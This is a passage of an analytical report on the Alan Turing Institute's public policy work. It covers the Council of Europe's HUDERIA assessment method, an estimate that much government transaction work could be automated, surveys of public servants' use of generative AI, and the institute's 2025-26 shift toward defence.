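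Robert Bancroft, also from the equality commission, said that public bodies mostly considered equality as part of their data protection impact assessments, which the law requires when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. He warned that loosening this requirement would also affect how much attention public bodies paid to fairness. If he was right, a data protection duty was prompting more ethical checks than the ethics guidance was.

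### A method for the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In 2019 it set up a committee to examine the case for a treaty on AI. Leslie served on the bureau that steered the committee's work, and the committee's policy group asked the Turing to develop a way of assessing AI systems. The Turing submitted its proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, in September 2021. A successor committee turned the proposal into HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

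The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes four elements: an analysis of the system and its context, consultation with the people it may affect, a detailed assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Suppose a city wants to predict which tenants will fall behind with the rent. It first records the system's purpose, its data and the people it could affect. Then it looks for risk factors in the setting (someone might lose their home because of a wrong prediction), the design (nobody can explain the model) and the way staff will use it (they have had no training).

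Next, the city lists the rights at stake, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and judges how severe and how likely each harm is. Severity depends on how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, and whether anyone could undo it. Losing a home is serious and hard to undo, even if it happens to only a few tenants. The city uses these judgements to decide how much further work the system needs, or whether to build it at all. If it goes ahead with a risky system, it consults tenants, reassesses the harms based on what they say, and plans how to prevent them and how tenants can get a remedy. It repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change.

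Much of this resembles the stakeholder impact assessment in the 2019 guide. Leslie wanted that assessment done even for back-office systems, whereas HUDERIA's first step allows low-risk projects to do less. HUDERIA also describes harms in terms of established human rights, which lawyers and courts already know how to argue about, and gives more attention to remedies.

HUDERIA ended up with less legal force than its designers had planned. An early Council of Europe draft would have put it in an annex to the Framework Convention on AI. The Council adopted the convention in May 2024, and the committee adopted HUDERIA separately on 28 November that year. The convention requires the countries that join it to manage AI's risks to human rights, but they can use any suitable method. HUDERIA is optional guidance without legal effect, and the Council does not intend it even as an aid to interpreting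 the convention.

HUDERIA is also unfinished. During the design stage, ECNL and Data & Society, two organisations that study technology and rights, warned that a workable version would take "a significant amount of work" to develop and test. The Council launched a training academy and a forum for users in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). That November, the committee adopted the first detailed resources, which list risk factors and areas of concern. Experts were still discussing an online tool in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026).

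The clearest sign that HUDERIA is being used comes from a Council of Europe (2026) committee report. Several of the 34 civil society organisations the committee had admitted as observers described HUDERIA as a model they used, applied or drew inspiration from. They were applying for observer status at the time, so they had some reason to praise the Council's work. A published assessment of a real system, with the changes that followed, would be stronger evidence.

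### Regulators and overlapping principles

The programme also worked on how to turn principles into checkable rules. In October 2022, the Turing opened the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. The hub researches technical standards for AI and shares knowledge about them. A standard might set out how to test a model for bias, and a council could then require its supplier to run that test. This would help departments that buy finished systems, where the 2019 guide is weak, if they write the standard into their contracts.

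*Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study by Turing researchers, proposed a shared centre of expertise because many regulators could not build up enough of their own. The need became more pressing in March 2023, when a government white paper proposed leaving AI to the existing regulators, each of which would apply five principles in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision. Most of these principles also appear in Leslie's guide, but by then they appeared in nearly every statement on AI ethics, so the overlap is weak evidence that the guide influenced the white paper. The government responded to the consultation on the white paper in February 2024, and The Alan Turing Institute lists a comment by the programme on what the response meant for regulation.

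Margetts thinks the UK needs more than this sector-by-sector approach. She told Pearson that the country has nearly 100 regulators, all having to deal with AI, while the EU has a single AI Act. She would combine the two approaches, because AI affects every part of society but has distinct implications in each sector. Her example of a chatbot that gives bad legal advice supports the point. A legal services regulator can recognise bad advice, but the fault may lie with the company that built the underlying language model and also supplies hospitals and banks. A central law could impose one set of duties on that company, covering all its customers. Margetts does not explain how to divide the work, and a combined system could leave firms answering to two authorities for the same fault.

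The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, examined AI in February 2020 and found three sets of ethical principles for the public sector: the Turing's, the Data Ethics Framework's, and those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The committee thought public bodies might not know which to follow, and asked the government to explain the purpose and status of each.

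The principles rarely conflict, since all three sets favour fairness and openness. The paperwork is more likely to cause trouble, and the Turing's later work added to it. A council that wanted to score families in 2025 could have filled in a stakeholder impact assessment, the government's 25-part ethics triage, a HUDERIA assessment and a data protection impact assessment, all of which have many questions in common. The law required only the data protection impact assessment, so a council short of staff would probably have started with that.

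## Studies of AI in government and the Turing's change of course, 2023 to 2026

While Leslie's team wrote guidance, other researchers in the programme measured how much work AI could do for government and how many public servants already used it. Their best-known result, which the Turing publicised in March 2024, was that AI could help automate roughly 84% of the repetitive transactions in about 200 government services.

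### How much work AI could do

The figure comes from *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), which defines a transaction as an exchange between a public body and a person or business that leaves a digital record, such as a passport application. The government keeps no complete public list of its services, so the researchers started from a list that civil servants maintain themselves and found 377 services, run by 57 central bodies.

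Counting the transactions was harder, because the government had stopped publishing the numbers in 2017. Straub and colleagues found counts for 118 services, using the old figures and a few newer ones from the web. They estimated the rest from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. The total came to about 965 million transactions a year, of which more than 600 million were checks on whether a vehicle is taxed.

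Many services only give out information, which computers already do without help. In 201 services an official has to decide something, and these handle about 143 million transactions a year. Of the 965 million transactions, 866 million were counted and 99 million were estimated from web visits. Most of the counted transactions come from the vehicle check, which is too large to be part of the 143 million. The estimated transactions could therefore make up a large share of the 143 million.

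To judge what a machine could do, at least one researcher went through each service's web page and application process and worked out what staff would have to do to provide it. They then picked matching tasks, such as filing documents or verifying information, from an international list of 193. The average service had about seven. Labour economists call a task routine if it is repetitive and follows explicit rules, and they assume that routine tasks are the easiest for computers to take over. Each service's score was the share of its tasks that were routine, and a score of 75% or more, a threshold taken from earlier research, made it "highly automatable". Of the 201 services, 149 reached that threshold, and they handle 84% of the 143 million transactions. Driving services scored high, and benefits and childcare scored low.

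The estimate of time saved covers 84 per cent of 143 million transactions a year, or about 120 million. Saving one minute on each would save 2 million hours a year, which is roughly 1,200 years of work for a full-time employee working about 1,690 hours a year. The one-minute saving was assumed rather than measured. If AI saved ten seconds per transaction, the total would be 200 years of work. The higher figure is equivalent to the work of only about one in 400 of the UK's 500,000 or so civil servants.

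The score also counts tasks and ignores how long they take. An application with nine one-minute filing tasks and one judgement that takes an hour would score 90%, although the routine part takes nine minutes out of 69. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that weighting all tasks equally could make the estimate too high or too low. They also had no measure of how much of the work computers already did, and AI would save no official's time on a licence renewal that is already fully automated. Departments would have to build the systems and check their output, and the services change often. Many of the 377 had not existed a few years earlier.

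However, the count leaves out councils, the health service and the work of maintaining existing claims, so the public sector has far more routine work than this. The 84% is best treated as a rough guide to where to look for savings. It also doesn't show how serious mistakes would be. Recording the details of a benefit claim is routine, but an error could leave a family without money.

By 2024, whether a task was routine was becoming a weaker guide to whether it could be automated, because language models can draft a letter or summarise a case without explicit rules. When the researchers re-examined 20 services with low scores, they judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 and high potential in one.

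### What public servants were already doing

Departments usually buy technology centrally and then train people to use it, but anyone with a browser could open ChatGPT. In November 2023, a year after its release, the programme surveyed 938 people working in the NHS, social care, the emergency services, schools and universities. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22% were using generative AI at work, ranging from 11% in social care to 36% in universities.

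The NHS staff said they spent almost half their time on bureaucracy and thought that AI, used well, could cut this to less than 30%, saving a day a week. This was a guess about a technology that only 17% of them used. Their answers about responsibility are more reliable because they were describing their own situation. Only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance. Leslie's guide had called for an unbroken chain of responsible people, but only 53% of users said they understood who was accountable for what the system produced.

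In October 2024 The Alan Turing Institute reported on a later survey of doctors. It found that 29% had used some form of AI, and that most of those users were optimistic about its benefits. Because the 29% covers every kind of AI, it should be compared with the 2023 figure of 33% for public-sector workers who used any AI.

The programme's researchers repeated the wider survey in March 2025. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* This time 3,362 people took part in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Of the 999 in the UK, 55% had used generative AI.

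The rise from 22% that Esnaashari and colleagues report compares two slightly different measures. The 2023 figure counts current users in five kinds of workplace. The 2025 figure includes people who had tried the technology and stopped, and its sample also covered ministries and councils. Across all the countries, about one in seven of those who had ever used AI no longer did. If the same was true of generative AI in the UK, about 47% were current users, still more than double the figure 16 months earlier. Both surveys recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its members are probably more at ease with technology than their colleagues.

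Employers were well behind their staff in using AI. Only 36% of the UK respondents said that their organisation had adopted it. In autumn 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, had surveyed 87 government bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. Many of the workers whose employers had not adopted AI were presumably using public chatbots on their own initiative, under terms written for consumers.

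Public sector staff who used generative AI mostly used it for office work. Across the four regions, more than 70% of users wrote emails with it and more than half used it for reports and other documents, while direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. Staff in social welfare and housing used it less than most, but those who did often used it for the minutes of meetings. Minutes of a meeting about a family can do harm, because they become part of the file that the next social worker reads. The 2019 guide called for somebody to assess such a tool before anyone used it, but a social worker with a free account can skip the assessment without knowing that it exists.

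The UK government issued a Generative AI Framework in January 2024 and replaced it with a broader AI Playbook in February 2025, a month before the survey. Only 8% of the UK respondents said they had heard of the framework, and 65% said there was not enough guidance. Among the American respondents, who had little reason to know about the framework, 9% said they had heard of it. This suggests that some people ticked names they did not recognise and that real awareness in the UK was below 8%.

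Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that the failure of policy to reach workers is a bigger problem than a lack of policy. They recommend communicating policy through supervisors and training, and attaching it to the tools themselves. Neither survey included questions about the Turing's own 2019 guide, but there is little reason to think that it had reached staff such as nurses who use chatbots.

Departments were also slow to follow their own rules. They are supposed to publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that they had published only 33 records by January of that year.

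In the 2025 survey, about 80% of users across the four regions said generative AI made them more productive. Fewer than 20% of UK users said it had raised what their employers expected of them, compared with more than half in South Africa. As with the 84% figure, nobody measured output, so by late 2026 the programme had produced good evidence that public servants used AI but almost none about how much time it saved.

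### Fewer projects and a turn to defence

By the time of the second survey, the Turing was cutting back its research. That April, EPSRC (2024) had published the funder's review, which recommended five more years of funding on several conditions, the most important being a change in how the institute was governed. The government's £100 million followed, and the Turing was to concentrate on fewer, larger projects.

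The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) states that managers reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, spun out or completed 78 of them. That total includes projects that simply finished, so the number cut was lower by an unknown amount. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote that the closures did not reflect on the quality of the work and that the institute's first ten years had shown it had to focus. The institute spent £9.2 million more than it received that year and covered the gap from reserves. Staff were unhappy with how the changes were handled, and in December 2024 many signed a letter criticising the leadership.

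Margetts's time as director ended in June 2025, according to Pearson. The following month Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute. Computer Weekly reported that he wanted a coherent programme of work to further the government's ambitions in defence, national security and "sovereign" technology, meaning technology that the UK controls. The Turing agreed to do more on defence. In its reply, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, it also promised to continue work on the environment and health where this supported the government's missions and the interests of its private funders. The published extracts contain no similar promise about public policy.

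The programme's decline seems to have begun before Kyle's letter, although the letter made a revival less likely. The review of projects took place in the financial year that ended in March 2025, and Margetts left before Kyle wrote.

Innes resigned at the end of August. On 3 September 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked the government in a written question about the "potential closure" of the programme, which the departure of both co-directors suggested, and about the effect on the institute's charitable mission. Lord Vallance, the minister, replied on 19 September and neither confirmed nor denied a closure. He said that the Turing was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects, that it was independent, and that it was handling the matter internally. He did not address the charitable mission. A minister can fairly leave an independent charity to decide which teams to keep, but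 his answer is in tension with a letter two months earlier about what the charity should work on.

In October the institute launched its new research programme. *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025) lists the main subjects as defence, national security, health and the environment. The annual report adds a "developing" function called Digital Society & Policy, which would respond to demand and bring in outside experts. This resembles how the Public Policy Programme worked in 2019. But the policy function had no director on the institute's science executive team, while health, environment and defence each had one.

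There seems to have been no public announcement that the programme closed. Its web pages were still up in spring 2026, with menus for people, projects and publications, and a listing for the AI Standards Hub. The November 2026 survey paper lists the programme as an affiliation for four of its five authors, but three of those four also have another, at University College London or at an organisation called pattrn.ai. The fifth, Jonathan Bright, who led the 2023 survey, lists only pattrn.ai. The fieldwork dates from March 2025, so the programme affiliation may just show where people worked at the time. It is unclear who now looks after the training workbooks, or who represents the Turing in the Standards Hub.

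The institute's descriptions of itself suggest that the Public Policy Programme has ended in practice. An October 2026 job advertisement in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists its mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. Public policy is not on that list. Health has also disappeared from it, and from the similar list in London Tech Week's *The Alan Turing Institute*.

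### What a national institute is for

Few people defended the Turing as it was. In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for it to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). Critics said that the institute had spread its money over many unimportant projects and had missed the rise of generative AI. The institute more or less conceded the first criticism when Innes drew the lesson about focus. As for the second, it was late to start building language models. In spring 2025 a Turing team spent six weeks making a small model that answers health questions and runs on a laptop, and in October 2026 the institute was advertising for a senior scientist to work on "sovereign language modelling". The Public Policy Programme is a partial exception to the second criticism,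 since its researchers were asking public servants about ChatGPT within a year of the chatbot's release.

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomed some defence work at the Turing but said that focusing almost exclusively on it was "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was". He argued in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* that the country needs a body to give "dispassionate advice". In Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, doubted that an institute limited to defence and a few projects in health and the environment could make a lasting difference to society's most pressing problems.

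The case for defence is partly financial. In 2024-25, before Kyle's letter, the subsidiary that receives the institute's defence and security income brought in £14.4 million of the institute's £49 million, so funders were already paying for this work. Some of it also needs secure data and close ties with the intelligence agencies, which an ordinary university department would struggle to arrange. Research on public services needs much less. The 2025 survey of 3,362 people cost £1.20 per person, or about £4,000 in total, plus staff time, and most of the researchers who ran it now have posts elsewhere.

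A university could therefore take over the surveys more easily than the advice, which officials had sought partly because it came from the national institute. Clement-Jones hopes for dispassionate advice, but the institute may struggle to provide it because it depends on a government grant and changed direction after a minister's letter.

The funder firmly backed a focus on defence. In April 2026 an independent panel found scientific excellence at the Turing but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel wanted the institute to adopt a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", bring back external scientific advice and agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money. The institute's chair, Doug Gurr, had just left to lead the competition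 regulator's board, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*, and George Williamson was about to take over as chief executive. UKRI gave the institute until September to produce a plan for independent assessors to examine.

On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education reported in *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* that a review had found "positive progress".
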